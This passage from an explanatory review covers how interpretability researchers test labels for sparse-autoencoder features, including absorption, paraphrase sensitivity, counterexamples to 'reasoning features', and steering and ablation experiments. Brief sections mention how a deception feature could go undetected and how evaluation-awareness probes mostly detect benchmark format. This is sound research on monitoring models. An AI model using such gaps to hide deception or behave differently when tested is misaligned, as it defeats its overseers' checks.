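According to the same comment, weak activations do matter to a model's predictions, though removing them does less harm than removing strong ones. Later computations might combine several weak activations. A model might represent deception partly through weak activations of features with unrelated labels, and a researcher who ignored weak activations would then miss it. This is a conjecture, but the usual labels wouldn't reveal such a case because they describe strong activations.

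The second reply, rounding weak activations to zero, works better for some purposes than for others. Ignoring activations below 5 in the table raises the PPV from 15% to 64%, but it discards 900 of the 1,540 activations where the concept was present. A cut-off of 10 raises the PPV to 100% but leaves only 100 of the 1,540. The critique makes the same point about using the code-error feature as an alarm, where a low threshold causes too many false alarms and a high one misses errors. A later comment suggests ignoring everything below about half the maximum, which might suit someone who wants to know what a model is "strongly thinking about".

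According to Templeton and colleagues, rounding small activations to zero can improve the PPV without making the SAE's approximation of the model much worse. However, the approximation error is squared, so leaving out an activation of 10 adds roughly 100 times as much error as leaving out an activation of 1. Weak activations could therefore affect later layers and still make little difference to this measure. A cut-off that a researcher applies when reading a feature also doesn't change the model, which still computes with whatever the weak activations represented, so the label may be accurate only for the unit with the cut-off.

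More recently, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found similar problems in another language model, Llama 3.1. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, they tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with publicly available SAEs. They could extract features with recognisable meanings, but some activated in unexpected ways, like the coffee feature in the title, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. If two features both fit the label "coffee", we can't tell from a high PPV for each why the SAE has two.

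Labelled features may account for only part of a layer's activity. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a model on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. Fifteen features that seemed to carry information about the names explained 30.7% of the variance in the activations at the last token, while the full SAE explained 99.7%. Even if all fifteen labels are right, the layer isn't mainly about the names.

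### Inputs that should activate the unit but don't

A sample of inputs that activate a unit can't include concept inputs on which the unit is inactive. Finding those in ordinary data requires searching for the concept itself. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to do this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated how relevant each concept was from 0 to 10. A feature's hit rate is the share of relevant snippets that activate it. An advantage of this method is that the language model only has to recognise the concept, not invent examples that represent all the ways it comes up. But the snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, contained too few references to the Golden Gate Bridge to measure that feature's hit rate. For the other features, the labels were imperfect descriptions, and there was some evidence that several features together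 represent a broad topic.

Tian and colleagues tested features on newly written texts without using a written description, or label, of the concept. For each feature, they drew 15 activating snippets from 2 million tokens of text, taking the ten strongest and five from a sample that favoured stronger activations. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then wrote ten new texts of the same kind. Adding labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too broad, so they left labels out. They therefore measured the hit rate for whatever the 15 snippets seem to have in common, not for a particular label.

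The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested did well. To check whether bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini caused the failures, people compared 62 of its texts that had failed to activate a feature with examples that did activate it. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% for real examples they hadn't seen. So bad writing doesn't explain most of the failures. A label could still be too broad if its feature responds to something narrower that neither the people nor the language model noticed.

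The average hit rate fell from 92% to 94% in SAEs with 65,000 features to 85% to 87% in those with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend, including one meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active at least 15 times in the 2 million tokens and stayed active on at least 90% of their own snippets after trimming. This excluded 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature ones. The trend held after they controlled for how often features were active, but they couldn't measure the rarest features.

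### Feature absorption

A general feature sometimes misses inputs because a more specific feature activates in its place. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is easy to check. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B appeared to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

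The direction of the "short" feature included a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as the one in the main feature's direction. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on that word as the main feature typically was on other words, so the SAE's reconstruction contained about the usual amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling of the word.

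Absorption happens because SAE training penalises total activation. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and the word "short" contains both. The SAE can represent the word in either of two ways:

- **Two features:** "starts with S" and "short" are each active at 1, for a total of 2.
- **One feature:** a single feature points halfway between the two directions and is active at √2, for a total of about 1.41.

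Both reconstruct the model's activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Since "short" always starts with S, the combined feature never adds "starts with S" to a word that starts with another letter. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" feature that is active on words that start with S, except "short".

Chanin and colleagues showed the effect in a small simulation with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept stopped activating when both were present. It therefore misses a fifth of the inputs that contain its concept, which reduces its hit rate from 100% to 80%. Its PPV stays at 100%, so sampling everything that activates it would give a perfect result.

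They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in SAEs that allowed fewer features to be active at once. Absorption could explain part of the decline that Tian and colleagues found, though they didn't measure how much. The missing "al-" tokens of the Arabic script feature may be another example, since a more specific feature was active on them instead.

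Chanin and colleagues expect their measure to miss many cases of absorption, because it counts only those where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. The measure also requires a concept whose presence researchers can verify. Deception takes many specific forms, such as forging invoices. If absorption affects a deception feature, the feature might be inactive on forged invoices even though every activation a researcher samples is a real case of deception.

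### Features that disappear when the wording changes

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. (They are a different group from the one that tested GPT-4's labels.) They used TopK SAEs, which rank the features on each input and keep only the k highest. A feature can therefore become inactive because other features now score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed.

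In SAEs for GPT-2, they varied the number of features and k separately. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which they call rare, the average share that stayed active was as follows:

| What they varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Number of features (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

So raising k made rare features less reliable, while adding features made little difference. This qualifies the earlier finding about wide SAEs, at least for this design, because people who train larger SAEs often also raise k. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, quadrupling the number of features with k fixed at 64 reduced the share slightly, from 67.2% to 64.7%. Common features were much more stable. In the GPT-2 SAEs, features active on at least half of inputs stayed active on more than 95% of paraphrases.

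The result for k seems to conflict with those of Tian and of Chanin, who found that allowing more active features raises hit rates, but the studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues paraphrased whole texts and averaged the model's activations over each text's tokens before applying the SAE. Their "rare" features are also much more common than many that Tian and colleagues tested, which could be active on as few as 15 tokens in 2 million. Both effects may be real, because a higher k makes an SAE less likely to merge features but also lets in more features whose activations are barely large enough to be kept.

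Of the active features closest to the cut-off, 94.1% became inactive after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. In one case, a feature fell from 128th, the lowest rank that counted as active, to 155th, although the paraphrase kept the sentence's meaning. These results support Templeton and colleagues' view that very weak activations mean little, because an activation that depends on exact wording is a poor sign of what a text is about. But some features may represent wording rather than meaning, and a paraphrase test would wrongly classify those as unreliable.

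Huang and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that rewards keeping a text's active features above their competitors when the wording changes. On new texts, this raised the share of rare GPT-2 features that stayed active after paraphrasing from 46.7% to 55.5%, with little change in reconstruction error. It didn't help in Gemma.

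## Evidence from inputs built to refute a label

Suppose a unit seems to respond to reasoning, but might only respond to phrases such as "I need to" that usually accompany it. This is hard to determine from ordinary text, because the two nearly always occur together. Of 10,000 passages, 500 might contain both, 9,480 neither, 15 only the phrases and 5 only the reasoning. A unit that responds only to the phrases would be active on 515 passages, 500 of which contain reasoning, so the wrong label, "reasoning", would have a PPV of 97%. Its hit rate would be 99%, because the unit would be active on 500 of the 505 passages that contain reasoning.

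Only 20 of the 10,000 passages could expose the mistake. A researcher can write more passages like these 20 by keeping the phrases and removing the reasoning, or by keeping the reasoning and changing the phrases.

Searching existing data for near-matches is less effective, at least for images. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) had a language model label units from images that activate them and comparison images that don't. When they chose comparison images that lacked the concept but otherwise resembled the activating images as closely as possible, the labels were worse (F1 scores of 59% to 64%) than with random comparison images (66% to 70%). They infer that real images differing only in the concept are rare.

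### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues first saw this feature activate on a Python function that took the inputs `left` and `right` but returned `left + rihgt`. Several labels fit that observation, including "Python bugs", "typos", "typos in code" and "errors in code". The next inputs separated them:

| Input | Feature | What it does to the label |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and Scheme | Active | Widens it beyond Python |
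| The same misspelling in English directions ("turn rihgt") | Inactive | Narrows it from typos in general to code |
| Division by zero | Active | Widens it beyond typos |
| A request to print a message −1 times | Active | Widens it to invalid inputs |

In existing data, Templeton and colleagues also found the feature active on array overflows, attempts to add text to a number, and false assertions such as 1 == 2. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. They did not claim that it covers all of them, and suspected that many other features represent different kinds. The tests are therefore little evidence of the feature's hit rate.

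These tests do not rule out every rival label. The code came from terminal sessions, where an error message often follows a mistake, so the feature might respond to signs that an error message is coming. A buggy file outside a terminal session would help to test this. The request to print a message −1 times is slight evidence against this label, since Python runs it without an error and prints nothing, but the model may have predicted an error anyway.

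Another useful test would be a program that misspells a variable as `rihgt` everywhere and so still works. The division-by-zero example shows that the feature can be active without a misspelling, but not that it stays inactive when a misspelling in code is harmless.

### Varying the format and the concept separately

When a cue and a concept usually occur together, a researcher can build inputs that cover all four combinations of the two. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Researchers often look for this ability by training a linear probe (whose output is the activation of a direction) to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice.

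Devbunova used Llama 3.1 8B and had another model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format. For casual text from an evaluation, Devbunova took the opening lines of conversations in a test dataset. One probe learned from the usual comparison and another from all four combinations. They classified these shares of the texts as evaluations:

| Text | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|
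| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual text from a test dataset | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe almost perfectly separates the two kinds of text it was trained on, but it mostly detects format. Devbunova matched text lengths across the two training sets, so length doesn't explain the separation. Formal language doesn't explain it either, since the probe classified almost no requests as evaluations when rewriting changed only their tone.

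The results for casual text are harder to interpret. Nothing in the opening line of a conversation shows that it comes from a test, so the usual probe's 0% is hardly a failure. The retrained probe may have scored 100% by learning to recognise that dataset. The rewritten requests are better evidence, but they refute only the label "this text is part of an evaluation", not "this text looks like an evaluation". The second label may matter more to someone who wants to know whether a model will behave differently when tested.

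### Building counterexamples in bulk

An SAE can have millions of features, so researchers have tried to automate the search for difficult inputs. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose comparison sentences that are similar to the sentences that activate a feature. They report that these sentences refute labels more effectively, and that automatic labels tend to be too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses passages where the feature is inactive but a feature with a similar direction is active. If a language model reads the label and wrongly predicts activation on these passages, the label is probably too broad. But a label that is too narrow can pass, because the feature is inactive on all of them.

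Writing new texts from the label can also show that it is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature labelled as responding to web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

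A generative model can remove a concept from an image and keep the rest. Meissen and colleagues found that using such edits for comparison, instead of random images, slightly improved GPT-4.1's labels for features of faces, raising F1 from 65.9% to 67.2%. But F1 fell from 69.6% to 65.2% for satellite images and from 68.4% to 60.5% for images of tissue. Glasses and hats are easy to remove from a face, but it isn't clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water.

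### Candidate features for reasoning

Researchers commonly look for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text and keeping the features whose activations differ most. The solutions also differ from other text in wording, so Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to refute the label. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

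1. It activates reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
2. It doesn't activate on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. Its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 reasoning passages and 1,000 passages of general text, each cut to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked features by Cohen's d:

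d = (mean on reasoning − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group, d is 1. The candidates were the top 100 features in each configuration, usually a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts. There were 22 configurations: 14 main ones, six with additional models and two with other ways of ranking features. The average d of the candidates in the main configurations ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

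These differences are medium to large by convention, but they don't make a feature a good detector. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues also ranked features by how often a random reasoning passage activates them more strongly than a random passage of other text. For the top 100 features, this happened only 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Many candidates therefore barely met the first criterion even before anyone tried to refute them.

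Ma and colleagues tested each candidate feature with token injection. They found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few into text that contained no reasoning. Most of their eight methods added three tokens to a 64-token passage, for example at the beginning or scattered throughout. Others added short phrases. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and used the most effective method for each feature.

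In the main configurations, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of candidates by a d of at least 0.2, conventionally a small effect. Between 23% and 66% showed a large effect, meaning a d of at least 0.8. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2, an older model family, where at most 8% of candidates showed a large effect.

The tokens can produce a large d even when they activate a feature less strongly than reasoning does. In one configuration, inserting tokens closed 94% of the gap in mean activation between non-reasoning text and reasoning, but only 36% of the gap in the median. The mean depends heavily on a minority of very strong activations.

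**Counterexamples from a language model.** Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 of the remaining candidates in each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples:

1. Gemini reads the tokens and reasoning passages that activate the feature most and suggests what it responds to.
2. It writes five passages that fit the suggestion but contain no reasoning. It also rewords five of the reasoning passages, keeping their meaning.
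3. The researchers run all ten through the model. If the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages was 100, a passage without reasoning counts as a counterexample above 50, and a reworded passage counts below 5.
4. They repeat this for up to ten rounds, or until they have three counterexamples of each kind.
5. Gemini reviews the evidence and decides whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature.

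None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of these verdicts. None of the 117 features from the additional models passed either. In statistics covering 153 features, the search took at most two rounds for three quarters of them. It took all ten rounds for three features, so it may not have found three counterexamples of each kind for those.

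One feature was active on a passage about sharing 17 candies between two children. It was almost inactive when Gemini reworded the passage without "I" and "need to", though the new version still included the calculation that each child gets 8 with 1 left over. It was strongly active on bookshelf instructions that began "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece". Gemini concluded that the feature responds to first-person planning language. Another feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", whether the passage was about multiplication or packing china.

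### Why sparsity might favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might find cues for reasoning more easily than reasoning itself. Suppose the model's activations on a reasoning passage are

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that is always present, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions at right angles to the cue and to one another, and b sets its overall size.

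Suppose also that the SAE already has one feature for each of the k directions. Without a penalty on activation, it could reconstruct h perfectly. With a penalty of λ per unit of activation, the best solution shrinks the amount in each direction by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than that. This removes little of the cue, because all its strength is in one direction, but it can remove nearly all of the varying part, because each direction contains so little of it.

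For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that each amount shrinks by 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The varying part starts with the same squared length on average, but how much survives depends on the number of directions:

| Directions for the varying part | Typical amount in each | Squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
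| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

The theorem gives an upper limit on what survives. With u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b), the expected squared length is at most

b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

so it falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K strongest features. This differs from feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one, because here the SAE loses whatever is spread too thinly.

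The theorem assumes that different pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If they also shared a direction for reasoning itself, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the penalty would preserve it just as well. So the theorem explains why an SAE would miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, but it doesn't show whether real models spread it that way. Ma and colleagues use the theorem only to motivate their experiments.

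### What the counterexamples refute

A few strong counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that a feature responds *only* to reasoning. They can't be used to estimate its PPV on ordinary text, because Gemini wrote them as counterexamples and they may rarely occur there. A feature could respond *mainly* to reasoning in practice and still fail this test. The token injection test is similarly strict because even a small rise in activation excluded a candidate from the search for genuine features.

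The verdicts also depend on what counts as reasoning. Gemini's examples of text without reasoning include someone looking for pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf, and a prisoner planning an escape, but both people are arguably reasoning. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes a related problem, in which AI agents trying to refute a hypothesis choose a test whose result the hypothesis doesn't predict. The label "reasoning" doesn't predict that a feature will be inactive on a sensible plan.

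Some of the reworded passages have the opposite problem. One original passage described someone thinking about which areas of AI had advanced recently, but Gemini's version only stated the conclusion, that generative AI is advancing rapidly, and left out the thinking. The candy passage is much better evidence because its reworded version still contains the calculation.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by comparing activations. A model might represent reasoning through many features together, or through features that respond to both reasoning and its usual wording. Their selection method may also have missed better candidates. It compared activations on reasoning text and general text, which favours features that respond to the style of worked solutions, and only the top 100 features went on to the later tests.

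### Choosing brain regions with harder comparisons

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, looked for regions of the human brain that respond to each of 260 visual concepts. They used difficult comparisons to choose the candidates as well as to test them. Their data came from brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 photographs. The scans divide the brain into small blocks called voxels and provide an estimate of each voxel's response to each photograph.

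For each concept, a generative model made three sets of pictures:

- pictures that show the concept, such as a person surfing
- pictures of related things without it, such as a beach, a wave or a man fishing
- edited versions of pictures from the first set, with the concept removed or replaced and as much as possible of the rest unchanged

A model trained on the scans predicted how each voxel would respond to these new pictures, which nobody viewed in a scanner. Golbari and colleagues then calculated how far a voxel's average response to the concept exceeded its response to the ten related pictures that activated it most. They made a similar comparison between each original picture and its most activating edit. They call the resulting scores "specificity", but that word has other meanings, so "margin" is clearer here.

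An earlier method picks the voxels that respond most strongly to pictures of the concept. In the first person's brain, 73.4% of the regions it picked had a negative margin on new pictures. The region it picked for surfing, for example, also responded strongly to related scenes without surfing. Choosing voxels by margin, and reporting no region when the margin was negative, reduced that share to 23%. The share of concepts with a region that passed rose from 26.6% to 38.7%.

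If these are all percentages of the 260 concepts, as they appear to be, the new method reported a region for about 62% of them, and more than a third of those regions failed. But the standard is strict, because a voxel can respond more to the concept than to nearly all of the related pictures and still have a negative margin. This can happen because, if responses to 100 related pictures follow a bell curve, the ten strongest average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

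Real scans provide weaker support than the predictions. Golbari and colleagues checked whether each region had a larger margin for its own concept than for unrelated ones. Of 260 regions, 173 passed at the 5% level with predicted responses to related pictures, but only 47 passed with measured responses. About 13 would pass by chance. Many concepts appear in too few of the photographs for a good test, so a failed test doesn't show that the brain has no such region.

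Some comparison pictures were also faulty because they had large areas of sky when they were supposed to have none. Golbari and colleagues acknowledge that a region may respond specifically to a concept only relative to the alternatives they tried.

The same approach could improve the search for reasoning features. Researchers could rank all of an SAE's features by how much more strongly they respond to plainly worded reasoning than to text that has the usual phrases but no reasoning. A feature for "I need to" would then rank near the bottom instead of being among the 100 selected.

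### How many failed refutations count as support

A failed attempt to refute a label supports the label only to the extent that the attempt would probably have succeeded if the label were wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this severe testing, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) describes a severe test as one whose result has very different probabilities under rival hypotheses.

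Suppose division by zero has a 90% chance of activating the code-error feature if the right label is "errors in code" and a 5% chance if it is "typos in code". Seeing the feature activate then multiplies the odds in favour of "errors in code" by 18. A misspelled variable in a fourth programming language might have a 95% chance of activating the feature under either label. Testing it would then leave the odds unchanged, as would testing any number of similar misspellings.

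The same reasoning applies to a series of failed attempts. Suppose a label initially has a 50% chance of being wrong, and ten independent attempts to refute it fail. If each attempt had a 20% chance of exposing a wrong label, the chance that the label is wrong falls to about 10%. If each had only a 1% chance, the chance that the label is wrong falls only to 47%. This assumes that a correct label always survives. Ten inputs that one language model writes from one idea are far from independent, so they provide weaker evidence than ten independent attempts.

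No fixed number of failed attempts to refute a label is therefore enough to confirm it, but researchers can measure how good their search is. They could attach slightly wrong labels to features whose meaning they already know and count how often the search refutes them. They should also count how often it wrongly refutes the correct labels. Ma and colleagues report no such check. Their search refuted nearly everything quickly, so a feature that survived ten rounds would have been impressive. But without knowing how often a genuine feature would survive, we can't say how much refutation counts against the others.

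Deciding when to stop testing can also bias the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers look at results as they arrive, change their test sets and hunt for counterexamples, while ordinary statistical guarantees assume a plan fixed in advance. For example, someone who checks a growing sample ten times and stops as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level has nearly a 20% chance of a false positive. The paper proposes confidence intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* develops a similar method for ablation experiments on SAE features.

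Researchers often respond to a counterexample by revising the label, and systems such as *SAGE* (2025) automate this by testing and refining several candidate labels. The revised label will fit the counterexample that prompted it, so only new inputs can test it. "First-person planning language" explains both the candy passage and the bookshelf, but testing it would require inputs such as a first-person plan that avoids "need" and "should", or a diary entry that uses both words but contains no plan.

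## Evidence from steering and ablating a unit

Tests on inputs show what activates a unit, but not what the model does with the activation. To find that out, researchers change the activation while the model runs and look at the output. Steering sets the activation to a chosen value, usually a high one, and tests whether the unit is enough to produce some effect. Ablation removes the activation and tests whether the effect depends on the unit. Neither experiment shows that the concept activates the unit.

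It also matters what else changes. Suppose a unit has the label "French", and a researcher gets these results:

| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: English questions that get a French answer | 0% | 80% |
| Ablation: French questions that get a French answer | 98% | 90% |
| Ablation: arithmetic problems with a correct answer | 70% | 40% |

Steering the unit is usually enough to produce French, but ablating it hardly affects the model's French and harms its arithmetic much more. Someone who had measured only the first row would have thought the label was right. The last row is about causal specificity, meaning whether a cause has only one effect. A unit that affects everything the model does can cause French answers without being specific to French, just as a radio's on/off switch controls the news along with every other program.

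Even if a concept activates a unit and the unit affects the output, the concept may not affect the output through the unit. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, because many units influence each later unit. To test the whole chain, a researcher can check whether ablating the unit shrinks the concept's effect on the output.

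### Errors, sums and bridges

When Templeton and colleagues held the code-error feature at three times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for a program that had no error. At minus five times the maximum, the model ignored the misspelt variable `rihgt` and gave the result the program would have produced without the mistake. When the input also ended with an extra prompt symbol, the model rewrote the code correctly, though they warn that this result depends on details of the prompt.

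They also steered the addition feature while asking the model for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. At five times the feature's maximum activation, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This is better evidence for a label than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, because "addition" predicts one particular wrong answer, which disrupting the model in a general way would be unlikely to produce. Talk of bridges is less distinctive, since steering a different feature, for transit infrastructure, changed the model's advice on reaching a nearby grocery store from walking to walking across the bridge.

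All these labels came from texts on which the features were active. Templeton and colleagues steered the features on texts where they were inactive, so the results could have contradicted the labels.

### What extreme values show about normal use

Steering a feature to ten times its maximum takes it far outside its normal range. Steering it to minus five times its maximum does too, because these features are never negative in normal use. Such steering shows that the feature's direction can produce an effect, but at normal levels the feature might do something else or nothing noticeable.

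Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show how much steering strength can matter. They studied a feature in the language model Qwen3-1.7B whose most activating texts were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added different multiples of the feature's direction to the model's activations and asked questions such as "Are you sentient?" The activations had an average length of about 1,577.

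| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

When steered at +500, the model often wrote as a contemplative philosopher, whereas the label suggests that adding more of the feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. Much of this text was poor. Only 12 of 96 answers at +500 passed a test of repetition and vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

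A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting 200 times its direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. Of these answers, 89% were intact. The label "disclaimer" fits the texts that activate this feature but misses part of the effect of changing it. It isn't clear how common such cases are. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute this to the model's text breaking down at the strengths that would change its style.

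Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic steering in Llama 3.1, but the results were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context. They point out that Anthropic uses steering in its research both to control models and to confirm that labels are right. This sensitivity is a problem for both uses. If a researcher tries nine strengths at each of three layers, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of matching the label by coincidence, the chance of at least one match is 75%. A successful demonstration is therefore hard to assess without knowing how many settings the researcher tried.

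### Features with close neighbours

Steering one feature also partly steers any feature with a similar direction. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units along one adds 5 along the other. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest amount of steering that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, features with closer neighbours needed less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.55. The correlations in Llama 3.1 8B were weaker, between −0.16 and −0.27. Khan and colleagues explain this by proposing that the neighbours contribute to the effect. If so, successful steering may be the weakest evidence about an individual feature when that feature is easy to steer.

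Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work, but Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them for 300 features in each of four models. Duan measured two things:

- **Stability:** whether steering a feature pushes the model's next-token scores in the same direction in different contexts.
- **Collateral spread:** how many features in a later layer change noticeably, usually relative to the size of the effect on the output.

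In GPT-2 small, features with more crowded neighbourhoods tended to disturb more later features (correlation 0.47). In Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor was how strongly a feature's direction directly affects the next-token scores (0.46). No single predictor was best in every model, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

Duan then used these statistics to pick features that should steer cleanly, and tested them on new text. In Llama, these features disturbed about a quarter fewer later features, relative to their effect, than features Duan expected to steer badly. But they were no more stable: both groups had a stability of only 0.21 to 0.22, where 1 means that steering pushes the scores along the same line in every context. At the strength Duan used, the effect of steering a Llama feature on one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of its effect in general.

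### The Donkey Kong transistor

An input can activate a unit without being what the unit represents, and evidence from ablation has a similar gap. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied methods from brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers already know how this chip works, so the conclusions can be checked. The study treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

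Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. The chip had 3,510 transistors. Removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, removing any of another 1,565 stopped none, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

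No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of the addition of two numbers, and Donkey Kong may happen to need an operation that the other two games don't, though a fourth game might. The experiment correctly identifies which transistors Donkey Kong needs, but "Donkey Kong" is a bad description of what they do.

Measuring side effects isn't enough to prevent this mistake. The supposed Donkey Kong transistor would look perfectly selective, since both other games still work without it. As with the pictures shown to epilepsy patients, the result depends on having tested only a few alternatives. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. For a language model, the equivalent would be testing simple operations that many tasks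 share, such as copying a word or comparing two numbers, as well as whole tasks such as writing code.

### Measuring isolation

Several benchmarks measure whether an intervention changes one thing and leaves others alone. *RAVEL* (2024) uses facts about things such as cities. It lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities, and the task is to find a part of the model's activations that holds one of these attributes separately from the rest. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies the test to SAEs, gives the example of making a model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still says that people there speak French.

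The score averages two parts, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes as how well the target attribute changes ("cause") and whether the others stay the same ("isolation"). Both parts are essential because replacing all the activations for Paris with those for Tokyo would change the country, but also the language. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark in which half the questions are about the attribute that should change and half are about others, replacing all the activations fails completely.

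SAEBench trains a selection method on 7,000 examples to pick features for each attribute, then tests the selection on 3,000 others. For comparison, a method that learns its own directions for the task scores 0.87. A good score for an SAE would show that some group of its features isolates an attribute, but not that any single feature does. The isolation part of the score may also penalise sensible inferences. If an intervention changes only a city's country to Japan, the model's answer about the continent may change to Asia because that follows from the country.

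Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used ablation to measure how well a concept can be isolated. They tried to remove one concept at a time, such as sports from a set of news topics. The score is the drop in accuracy on that concept minus the average drop on the others. If accuracy falls by 60 points on sports and by an average of 10 on the other topics, the score is 50.

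With the relevant units set to zero, SAE features scored better than the model's own neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. They scored better in 38 of 40 with a gentler method, which reduces each activation according to how likely it is to come from the target concept. For example, if an activation of 50 has an 80% chance of coming from sports, the method lowers it to 10. This works better because a unit may be active for several concepts at different levels, and setting it to zero removes all of them. The isolation score therefore depends on both the unit and the intervention, and a low score after full ablation doesn't show that the unit carries no separable information about the concept.

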